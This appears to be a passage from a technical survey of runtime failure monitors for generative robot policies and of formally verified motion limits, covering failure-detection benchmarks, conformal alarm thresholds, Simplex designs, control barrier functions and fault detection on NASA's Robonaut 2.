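Monitors that check a policy's inputs usually measure how unfamiliar the scene is. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), includes such a check. A small network learns to imitate a second network with fixed random weights, using only observations from successful runs. The small network imitates well on familiar observations and badly on new ones, so its error serves as the unfamiliarity score.

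Robots sometimes succeed in unfamiliar scenes. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), simulated robots closed boxes of unfamiliar sizes in 41% of attempts. Three monitors that compared the scene with earlier successful runs raised a false alarm every time the robot closed the box.

### Checking whether successive plans agree

Agia and colleagues' own monitor, Sentinel, examines the proposed actions. If a policy plans 16 steps and executes eight, the last eight steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. A robot that is doing well should more or less keep to its plan. Sentinel's consistency check, called STAC, adds up the disagreements over the run:

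$$\eta = \sum_i D\bigl(P_i,\; P'_{i+1}\bigr)$$

P_i is the distribution of actions in the old plan for the overlapping steps, P′_{i+1} is the distribution in the new plan for the same steps, and D is a statistical distance between the two distributions. STAC estimates each distribution from many sampled plans because any two individual plans can differ by chance, for instance when the arm could pass an obstacle on either side.

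In the box-closing task, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of successful runs. It caught only 44% of failures when the policy failed in a consistent way, such as by stalling. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model to check video of the run for whether the robot is making progress. This raised the detection rate to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points.

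On a real robot that pushed a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and the full system caught all ten, and each raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The alarms came after nearly ten seconds on average. GPT-4o, one of the models that judged the videos, took an average of 14 seconds to answer, which Agia and colleagues considered acceptable for failures that need no urgent response.

### Reading the policy's activations

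*SAFE* (2025) instead feeds activations from the VLA's last layer to a small network trained on both successful and failed runs. One version, SAFE-MLP, assigns each moment a value between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. The other, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with a memory of earlier moments. Both versions compute a score in less than a millisecond.

The usual measure for comparing such monitors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successful runs with a false alarm as the alarm threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. For example, ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs, and if the failed run has the higher score in 78 of them, the AUROC is 0.78. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.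 AUROC is not tied to a particular threshold, so it gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection delay.

Across four simulated benchmarks, SAFE-MLP averaged 0.78 on tasks it had not been trained on. On a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, no method scored above 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks.

*SAFE* also notes that run length can distort such comparisons. The LIBERO simulator ends a run when the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it continue to a time limit, so every failed run is longer than the successful ones. A monitor that only measured elapsed time would therefore have a perfect AUROC. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares the scores in each task at the length of that task's shortest run.

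### Progress probes

Training on failed runs requires someone to collect them. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid this by estimating how much of the task remains. In a successful run of length T, they label each moment t with the share of time left:

$$\zeta_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

The label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of one layer's activations plus a constant, learns to predict it. During operation, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with the share that would normally remain, given the average length μ of successful runs:

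$$s_t = \hat\zeta_t - \left(1 - \frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, a quarter of the task should remain after 15 seconds. If the probe estimates that 0.7 of the task remains, the score is the difference, 0.45, which suggests that the robot is far behind. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A robot that is ahead of schedule has a negative score and causes no alarm.

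Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the method, published in October 2026, on π0.5, an open VLA they fine-tuned on 5,000 simulated demonstrations. They trained the monitors on 300 successful runs of six tasks and tested them on 600 other runs, half of which failed. They trained SAFE on 300 failed runs as well.

The comparison includes two versions of FAIL-Detect, one measuring unfamiliarity in the images and the other in the activations. It also includes both parts of FIPER, the second of which measures uncertainty in the proposed actions, and Robometer, a four-billion-parameter vision-language model that judges progress from video. The table gives AUROC for whole runs and for single moments, where the monitor must distinguish moments after a failure from normal ones. For new tasks, the team trained on three of the six tasks and tested on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations.

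| Monitor | Signal | Trained on failures | Runs | Moments | Runs, new tasks | Moments, new tasks | Time per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect (images) | Inputs | No | 0.881 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 7.3 ms |
| FIPER (novelty) | Inputs | No | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 | 0.557 | 0.25 ms |
| SAFE-MLP | Activations | Yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE-LSTM | Activations | Yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.803 | 0.18 ms |
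| FAIL-Detect (activations) | Activations | No | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | 0.571 | 0.17 ms |
| Progress probe | Activations | No | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 0.794 | 0.026 ms |
| FIPER (uncertainty) | Actions | No | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 | 0.800 | 1.1 ms |
| STAC | Actions | No | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.482 | 0.434 | 0.40 ms |
| Robometer | Video | Yes | 0.779 | 0.666 | – | – | 550 ms |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Video | Yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | – | – | 550 ms |

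On whole runs, the progress probe scores higher than every other monitor that needs no failed runs for training, but lower than both versions of SAFE and the fine-tuned Robometer. On single moments, seven of the nine other monitors score higher than the probe, including four that also need no failed runs. The probe's main advantage is that its whole-run score hardly changes on new tasks, while the scores of monitors that measure unfamiliarity fall by more than 0.2. It is also about 20,000 times faster than Robometer.

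STAC, which had done well in 2024, performed no better than chance. *SAFE* had also found STAC to be near chance on π0, an earlier VLA in the same family, but it scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on π0-FAST, a variant that generates its actions differently. A consistency check that works for one policy may therefore be useless for another, so a robot's owner would have to test it again after changing the policy.

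The problem with run lengths may also inflate the probe's score for whole runs. Once a run has lasted longer than μ, the expected share becomes negative, so the score keeps rising even if the probe's estimate stays the same. If failed runs continue to a time limit, some of the 0.909 comes from their length. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not describe a correction like SAFE's.

With thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the progress probe had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through the run, 19% halfway through and 64% by the end. SAFE-MLP caught 77% by the end, but its alarms came later on average. No monitor caught more than 11% of failures in the first quarter of a run.

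The hardware test used a Franka arm on six tasks, and half of the 120 runs were again failures. For single moments, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. A value that far below 0.5 means the probe usually rated normal moments as more alarming than failed ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans change the image, and therefore the activations, too little for the probe to detect.

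On familiar tasks, the probe's reported average is 0.78, the highest of any monitor, but its six task scores average 0.72. The task scores for FAIL-Detect on activations average 0.76, not the reported 0.69. The reported averages may pool all the runs, but the probe's lead on familiar tasks is doubtful either way. On new tasks, the reported averages match the task scores, with 0.81 for the probe and 0.69 for FAIL-Detect. The probe scored 0.84 on pouring beans when that task was new to it and 0.26 after training on it, which is hard to reconcile. With ten failures per task, chance could explain part of the difference.

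### Good separation, frequent warnings

A high AUROC doesn't mean that a supervisor would tolerate the monitor. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the success rate of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear probe to recognize the last steps before a failure. Within the failed runs, the probe separated those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972.

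The alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with an unaltered image. On those same runs, the monitor issued an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often fails even with a clear view. Still, a supervisor of ten such robots would receive about 33 warnings per round of tasks.

The AUROC of 0.972 was inflated because the training and test runs used the same tasks and starting positions. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They caution that the probe may partly detect a degraded image or the stage of the task instead of an approaching failure.

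### How successful runs can set a threshold

A threshold set at a percentile of single-step scores limits the false alarm rate per step, but a run has many steps, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the run can still be high. Conformal calibration limits the rate per run by setting the threshold from the highest score in each run, since a run has a false alarm if its highest score passes the threshold.

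Suppose an engineer has recorded n successful runs and sorted their highest scores from smallest to largest. If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions, nothing distinguishes it from the recorded ones, so its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the order. With the threshold at the k-th smallest recorded score, a false alarm occurs only if the new score lands in one of the places above it. Barring ties, the probability is

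$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1}$$

To keep this at or below a chosen rate α, the engineer takes

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 100 runs and a rate of 5%, 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, so k is 96 and the threshold is the fifth-highest score. The new run causes a false alarm only if it ranks among the top five of 101, which has a probability of 4.95%. The calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the noise, unlike the CUSUM thresholds discussed earlier. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, derives the bound for STAC's score, and SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes over the course of a run.

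The number of recorded runs limits how low a false-alarm rate can be guaranteed. With n runs, the lowest guaranteed rate is 1/(n + 1), which requires setting the threshold at the highest score. Agia and colleagues calibrated the chair-pushing monitor on ten runs, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was about 9.1%. Guaranteeing a 5% rate requires at least 19 runs, and a rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999.

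The 4.95% is also an average over all the sets of 100 runs that the engineer might have recorded. About one set in twenty would give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 9% or more. Even at 5%, a robot that performs 30-second tasks throughout an eight-hour shift would raise about 48 false alarms in 960 runs.

### Where the bound stops

The false-alarm bound depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones. Suppose a worn gearbox makes the arm hesitate and raises every score enough that 20 of the 100 recorded runs would have exceeded the threshold. The false-alarm rate would then be around 20%, and the calibration would not reveal the change. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear and sensor drift among the reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment.

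When SAFE was calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, false alarms also exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends the method to conditions that differ from those of the calibration runs.

Even when the bound on false alarms holds, it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that ignored the robot and drew one random number per run would satisfy the bound. Calibrated on 100 runs, it would raise false alarms in about 5% of successful runs and catch about 5% of failures. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee of detecting failures, and that such a guarantee would require failed runs for calibration. Even with those runs, the guarantee would cover only failures like the recorded ones.

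As with human supervisors, the share of alarms that are real depends on how often failures occur. The progress probe detects 64% of failures and raises false alarms on 5% of successful runs. In a benchmark where half of the runs fail, 93% of its alarms would be real, but for a robot that fails 2% of the time, only 21% would be.

### Other monitors from 2026

Several teams have tried to raise alarms earlier or train monitors with fewer resources. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a proposed chunk of actions before the robot executes it. One network scores the current image for signs of failure. Another predicts what the first network's internal summary of the scene will be after the chunk, and the monitor scores that prediction too.

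With OpenVLA on LIBERO, the average detection time for ReAP, Liu and colleagues' monitor, was a third of the way through a failed run, compared with about 64% for SAFE-MLP. Missed failures count as 100% in this measure. ReAP's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, was 77%. FIPER's was 81%, but its average detection time was 81% of the way through. ReAP therefore detects failures earlier than FIPER but is somewhat less accurate, a trade that could be worthwhile for a robot that might drop something heavy.

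In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) address a flaw in how SAFE learns, which is that it treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even though the robot may have done everything right until it dropped an object. Their training rule instead requires the highest failure score in a failed run to exceed the highest in a successful one. It also requires scores within a failed run to be higher after their sharpest jump than before it. They report balanced accuracy up to 11.7% higher than the best earlier classifier's, and their method doesn't require anyone to mark when the failures began.

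Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMonitor*, built a monitor at Siemens that needs only the instruction and the camera images during operation. After training on 52 labelled runs, it correctly identified the current phase of the task 93% of the time. It was much weaker at recognizing failures, with an average precision of 46%, which means roughly that, averaged over thresholds, fewer than half of the moments it flagged were failures. Training on 100 runs raised the average precision to 72%.

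Ajith and colleagues observed no false attempts at recovery in 80 runs under the monitor's supervision, 40 of them on a real robot. This result is encouraging, but it is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Because the monitor uses only cameras, it is easy to add to any robot but receives no joint signals.

### Failed tasks and failing actuators

Even in monitors that receive joint readings, there is little incentive to use them to detect actuator faults, because the benchmarks don't reward it. Simulators check whether the object ended up in the right place, and on real robots people mark when they judge that the task went wrong. A robot that puts a knife in a bowl while squeezing far too hard, or after striking the table, counts as successful. That run may then be used to calibrate the monitor, which would help set the alarm threshold too high to flag the same behavior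 next time.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built. PaliGemma had learned from images and text but not from robot actions. Its probe detected failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.93 for the π0.5 probe in the same experiment. A person watching the video could therefore probably notice most of what the π0.5 probe detects.

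The monitors are also limited by how often the policy runs. The progress probe calculates a score in 0.026 milliseconds, but it has to wait for the policy's next set of activations. With a new chunk every 0.4 seconds, a 1 kHz control loop completes 400 cycles between scores. An impact lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds would coincide with a new camera image only 2.5% to 5% of the time.

Few benchmarks insert faults below the policy. The most thorough is by Jo and colleagues, who locked one joint of a simulated Franka arm, limited that joint's range or increased its friction. They ran 2,000 trials for each condition. π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of the trials without a fault. The table gives its success rate with one faulty joint. Joints are numbered from the base to the wrist.

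| Faulty joint | Locked | Friction setting multiplied by 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 60.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 34.0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| Average | 48.4% | 55.1% |

With joint 5 locked, the robot still completed 87% of its tasks. A monitor that predicted task failure perfectly would have raised no alarm in any of those runs. This could endanger someone standing beside the arm, because a robot with a locked joint may not be able to move out of the way.

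Jo and colleagues trained a small network to recognize from the last few joint movements whether a joint was faulty and which one, and used its output to correct the policy's commands rather than to raise alarms. With a locked joint, this raised the average success rate from 48.4% to 55.2%. The network's internal representations formed separate clusters for the different joints, even for friction faults absent from its training. The network could probably be turned into a monitor, but they report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay.

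They also found that the longer a fault had lasted before they removed it, the less often the policy recovered, so how quickly a monitor raised an alarm would matter. Adding random errors to the policy's commands produced quite different robot movements from locking a joint, so a benchmark that disturbs only the commands is a poor substitute for one with mechanical faults.

Timing faults have received even less attention. In a pilot test for *LIBERO-RIG*, executing commands 400 milliseconds late cut a VLA's success rate from 97% to 1%. This was the most destructive fault the team measured. The tasks were still possible, because recorded actions completed them when replayed with an adjustment for the delay. The team nevertheless left delay out of the main benchmark because they considered it an unfair test of the policy. They kept one delay condition for a separate check and planned to release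 the delay data as its own track.

*DynamicVLA* (2026) added delays to a policy designed to cope with them. The policy produced actions in chunks of 20, and calculating each chunk took about six control steps. With four extra steps of delay, the robot had to discard the first ten actions as out of date, which left just enough to last until the next chunk arrived. Performance held up until the added delay reached about four steps, then declined as the robot ran out of actions and had to wait.

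Neither timing test included a monitor, and the shortest delay in either was one full control step, which in LIBERO-RIG is 50 cycles of a 1 kHz loop. A benchmark for actuator oversight would need to insert joint and timing faults at known moments, record the joint signals at full speed, and count alarms whether or not the robot finished its task. Researchers could then measure detection delay in milliseconds instead of fractions of a run.

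## Proofs that limits on motion hold without a human in the loop

Engineers can also make some harmful motions impossible, so that nobody has to recognize what went wrong. A component below the learned policy can block every command that would move the hand faster than half a metre per second, whether the cause is a misread image, a misunderstood instruction or a bug. A proof about that component can cover every command the policy might issue, including ones no benchmark has tested. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, recommends enforcing limits during operation because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains infeasible. A proof about the blocking component holds only if the robot, its sensors and its timing meet certain conditions.

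### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design pairs a controller that engineers cannot verify with one they can. Lui Sha described it in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the machine, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software on those systems as they ran.

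The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. For a robot arm, the safe controller may do nothing but brake, so the monitor has to check that the arm could still stop in time after its next movement. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a shield that makes this check for arms working near people. Before each movement, the shield calculates the intended motion followed by a braking maneuver along the same path, and checks the whole sequence for every link of the arm and every part of the human body. If the sequence passes, the arm makes the intended movement. If it fails, the arm carries out the braking maneuver from the last sequence that passed.

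The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest and has a safe way to stay there. At every later step it has a verified way to stop, which it replaces only with another verified one. The proof doesn't depend on the learned policy, so it holds whatever the policy proposes.

A drawback is that the monitor may take over too often. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the robot back to its goal. If engineers can prove recovery only for a small region, the monitor has to take over whenever the robot leaves it, even when recovery is still possible. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarged the usable region by letting the robot choose among several safe controllers. They tested the design in two kinds of simulation and on a physical mobile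 robot that had to follow a path. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

### How fast a robot can move and still stop

If the safe controller only brakes, the speed limit follows from elementary physics. During a delay t, the robot continues at speed v and covers a distance vt. It then slows at a constant rate a and covers another v²/(2a). The highest speed at which it can stop within a distance d therefore satisfies

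$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = d \qquad\text{so that}\qquad v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad} - at$$

Suppose the robot has 10 centimetres in which to stop and can brake at 5 m/s².

| Delay before braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m/s |
| 10 ms (a fast monitor) | 0.95 m/s |
| 210 ms (the controller switch that Škerlj and Haddadin measured) | 0.40 m/s |
| 400 ms (a person who is paying attention) | 0.24 m/s |

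With an automatic monitor, the robot can move four times as fast as it could with a human on the stop button, but at that speed it depends much more on its brakes. If they deliver only half the expected deceleration, the robot with the 10-millisecond monitor needs 19 centimetres to stop, while the one with the human supervisor needs 10.6. An unexpected delay also matters more at the higher speed. If the monitor takes 50 milliseconds instead of 10, the stopping distance grows to nearly 14 centimetres. The proof must therefore assume the longest possible delay and the weakest possible braking, rather than averages.

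### Control barrier functions

Simplex hands over control completely. A safety filter usually changes the policy's command by as little as it can. Many filters use a control barrier function, written h, which is positive when the robot's state x is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a hand near a wall, h could be the distance between them. The filter permits a command u only if

$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

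where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, with γ a positive constant. The margin h may then shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it remains.

To see why this keeps the robot safe, consider the quantity $e^{\gamma t}h$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(e^{\gamma t}h\bigr) = e^{\gamma t}\bigl(\dot h + \gamma h\bigr) \ge 0$$

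so it never decreases. It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, and a robot that starts with a positive margin always keeps one. Mathematicians call a set that a system can't leave in this way forward invariant.

If the command is the hand's speed toward the wall, then ḣ = −u and the rule becomes u ≤ γh. With γ at 10 per second, the hand may approach at 0.5 m/s until it is 5 centimetres away. At 2 centimetres the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s.

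A robot with several joints usually has many commands that satisfy the condition. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use the standard method of choosing the permitted command ũ closest to the policy's command u:

$$\min_{\tilde u}\; \tfrac12\lVert \tilde u - u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl[f(x) + g(x)\,\tilde u\bigr] + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

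Here f describes how the state changes by itself and g how commands change it, so the expression beginning with ∇h is ḣ. A small computer can solve this problem in a few milliseconds, but Jäger and colleagues point out that such filters can introduce chattering, a rapid switching back and forth.

The condition is useful only if the robot can obey it. At 20 centimetres from the wall, the rule u ≤ 10h permits 2 m/s, but an arm that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 centimetres to stop from that speed. A better barrier function includes the stopping distance:

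$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where d is now the distance to the wall. If the arm brakes at a rate b, then ḣ = v(b/a − 1). At the limit, where h is zero, the condition requires b to be at least a. Full braking satisfies it, so the filter always has at least one permitted command, provided that a is no more than the brakes can really deliver.

### The margin needed between samples

The proof above assumes the command changes continuously, but a control loop holds each command until the next cycle. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) notes that the usual condition guarantees safety only if the robot computes and applies its input continuously. In the wall example, a command of 10h held for 50 milliseconds moves the hand half the remaining distance to the wall. If the command were held for 200 milliseconds, the hand would hit the wall, because the command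 would carry it twice the remaining distance.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove how much margin prevents this. Let T be the time between samples, and let η be the fastest rate at which ḣ can fall while the robot holds a command. With h positive in the safe region, one of their conditions at sample k is

$$\dot h_k \ge -\frac{c}{T}\,h_k + \frac{T\eta}{2}, \qquad 0 < c \le 1$$

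After a time s within the cycle, h is at least $h_k + s\,\dot h_k - \tfrac12\eta s^2$. Substituting the condition gives

$$h(s) \ge \Bigl(1 - \frac{cs}{T}\Bigr)h_k + \frac{\eta s}{2}\,(T - s)$$

Both terms are non-negative when s is between 0 and T, so h stays non-negative between samples as well as at them. Breeden and colleagues also prove that the added term Tη/2 is less than half the correction that an earlier method required.

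The added term keeps the robot from approaching closer once h falls to ηT²/(2c). If the speed of approach can increase at up to 5 m/s² while the command is held, and c is 1, this margin is 0.0025 millimetres for a 1 kHz loop and 6 millimetres at 20 Hz. A filter needs to run much faster than the policy whose actions it checks, because if it checked only once per 0.4-second chunk of actions, the margin would be 40 centimetres.

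Some filters accept small violations instead. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a robot with a small enough sampling error stays within a slightly enlarged set. If that set extends a centimetre past the intended limit, the designer can move the limit back by a centimetre. The filter in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of physical and semantic safety, includes a slack variable, which makes the limit soft. The filter can exceed a soft limit with a penalty, so the proof no longer applies.

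### Filters on real arms

Huang and colleagues tested their filter on a Franka arm with two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and had no collisions in 240 runs with it. That result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1%.

The filter also made one of the VLAs, π0.5, nearly useless. It pushed the arm into positions that the training data did not cover, and the model rarely recovered. Training on more varied demonstrations largely solved this. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, with 20 runs per cell. In the first row, every completed task also involved a collision.

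| Demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 30 | 45 | 35 | 70 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Ways around obstacles | Yes | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

The filter was still needed after better training. Without it, π0.5 trained on varied paths avoided a collision in only 80% of its sponge runs, and in 50% when the obstacles were unfamiliar. The filter covered only the robot's hand, so it would not have kept the elbow from hitting somebody.

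*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extended the protection to the wrist and forearm and tracked an obstacle that a person moved by hand. A small SO-101 arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

Agarwal explains why a filter with a safety proof can still allow contact. The proof assumes that the obstacle is stationary, that its shape and the robot's state are known exactly, that the robot starts in a safe state, and that the command is updated continuously. In the experiment, a depth camera estimated the shape, the robot held each command for a nominal 50 milliseconds, and the obstacle's position was updated only every fifth step. When no command satisfied all the constraints, the software sent the policy's original command to the arm.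 Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

In simulation, when an obstacle moved 30 centimetres away during the task, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the robot disturbed it from 46% to 22%. Giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion lowered this only to 18%, so better cameras would have prevented just a small share of the remaining collisions.

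A filter's intervention rate also matters, because each correction can push the policy away from its training data. Neither hardware test gives this rate. In simulation, Agarwal's filter altered about a quarter of commands, or five a second at 20 Hz, which is too many for a supervisor to review. Frequent intervention does not ensure protection. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), one version of a learned filter had intervention rates of 18% and 13% on two tasks, but 46% and 72% of runs still ended in collisions.

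### Limits at the motor drive

A filter on the hand's movement does not limit torque, because a blocked joint can push harder without moving. A limit on force has to act where the controller converts joint targets into torques.

One way to limit a joint's torque is to cap the gap between its target angle and its actual angle. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, a cap of 0.1 radians keeps the torque of a joint at rest within 10 newton-metres, whatever target the policy outputs. Half a metre from the joint, that allows a steady push of at most 20 newtons. The robot still needs a speed limit to control the first peak of force in an impact.

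Adding a motion limit after training can change how well a robot's policy works. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) points out that a policy learns from the combined effect of its commands and the joint controller, so engineers can't treat the two separately.

Too little torque can be as dangerous as too much. *Generalizing deep reinforcement learning across cable-driven parallel robot configurations with actuator-level policies* (2026) describes a robot that moves its tool with motor-driven cables, which can tangle if they go slack. The motor current i is proportional to the difference between the commanded speed u and the measured speed v:

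$$i = K(u - v)$$

The team keeps the current i between a minimum and a maximum, and calculates the permitted speed commands from u = i/K + v, where v is the motor's speed. If K is 2 amperes per unit of speed, the motor is turning at 3 units and the permitted current is 1 to 5 amperes, then the policy can command any speed from 3.5 to 5.5. This range excludes a command to stop, which would make the cable go slack.

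Designers also need to keep commands within what the motors can deliver, because a stability proof may depend on extra torque that a motor at its limit can't supply. In *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a Franka arm made five movements with its torque limits halved in software to imitate a weaker robot. The motors reached these limits in three of the five movements without a component that adjusted commands to the limits, and in none with it.

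All of these limits run in software that a bug or an intruder could alter. *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, a forum post, proposes a separate device between the controller and the actuator that would cap position, speed, acceleration and effort. Anyone could rerun its tests, which would include malformed messages and random inputs. The post presents no test results. Its author worries that unnecessary stops would encourage users to bypass the device.

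### Monitoring sequences of events on Robonaut 2

A limit on force is only as reliable as the sensor that measures it. Robonaut 2, a NASA humanoid that worked on the International Space Station, limits the force it applies by measuring the twist of springs in its leg joints. Its position sensors sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The error registered as an enormous torque, so the safety check froze the robot mid-task until controllers in Houston found the cause. Freezing was the cautious response, but an error that made the torque appear too low could have hidden a dangerous force.

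Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, set out to distinguish a faulty sensor from a real overload. They used R2U2, a monitor that checks rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and timing:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Box_{[0,3]}\,p$ | p is true now and for the next three time steps |
| $\Diamond_{[0,3]}\,p$ | p is true at least once in that period |
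| $p\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,3]}\;q$ | q becomes true in that period, and p is true until then |

R2U2 requires every time interval to have an end, so it reaches a verdict on each rule within a known delay. It can reject the first formula as soon as p is false, but needs three more steps to confirm it. The intervals also determine how much memory the monitor needs, which mattered because it had to fit into the space left on a chip beside the knee without slowing the joint controller. Adding the monitor raised the share of the chip's logic in use from 51% to 80%. Kempa and colleagues redesigned R2U2's algorithms to make them fit and proved that the new versions give correct verdicts.

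They based their first rule on the Robonaut engineers' description of the fault. The joint has two absolute position sensors and a motor encoder. If the two sensors differed by more than one radian, the rule treated the one that disagreed with the encoder as faulty. A Robonaut on Earth then developed the same fault, and recordings from it showed the encoder jumping to 998 radians, or about 159 full turns. The encoder could not be used to identify the faulty sensor if its own reading was also wrong.

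The revised rule looks for a sensor that jumps at the same moment as the encoder. It divides the sensor's range into six sectors. Let $a_n$ mean that sensor 1 is in sector n, and let e mean that the encoder's reading is impossibly large. The rule for sensor 1 is

$$(a_n \wedge \neg e)\;\wedge\;\Box_{[1,2]}(\neg a_n \wedge e)\;\rightarrow\;\text{sensor 1 is faulty}$$

In words, the sensor is in sector n while the encoder looks normal, and for the next two steps the sensor is outside that sector while the encoder looks abnormal. Kempa and colleagues played the recordings back through real Robonaut hardware on the ground. The monitor caught the fault and raised no false alarms during normal operation. The recordings had also guided the revision, so the test is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch faults that look different.

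The first rule rested on a false belief about the encoder. It took data from a real fault to expose this error, which a proof that the monitor evaluates its rules correctly could not have done.

Safety filters are just as vulnerable to wrong inputs. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s, reacts after 0.25 seconds and brakes at 1.6 m/s². With a safety margin of 20 centimetres, it needs 95 centimetres of clear floor to stop. If an old map shows an open aisle but a hidden pallet leaves only 80 centimetres, a filter that relies on the map will let the robot continue. One remedy is to require every limit to hold for every plausible position of the obstacle. The robot then slows down when its information is poor, but only if it can estimate how poor the information is.

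### Why a balancing robot has no simple safe stop

Braking, switching to a safe controller and pressing a stop button all depend on the robot having a state in which it can safely remain. When power is cut, an arm bolted to a bench reaches such a state once its brakes engage, but a walking humanoid falls over. In the Siemens study *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this difference the fail-passive gap. A humanoid's safe state is to stand still and keep its balance, which requires continuous power, working sensors and a working controller.

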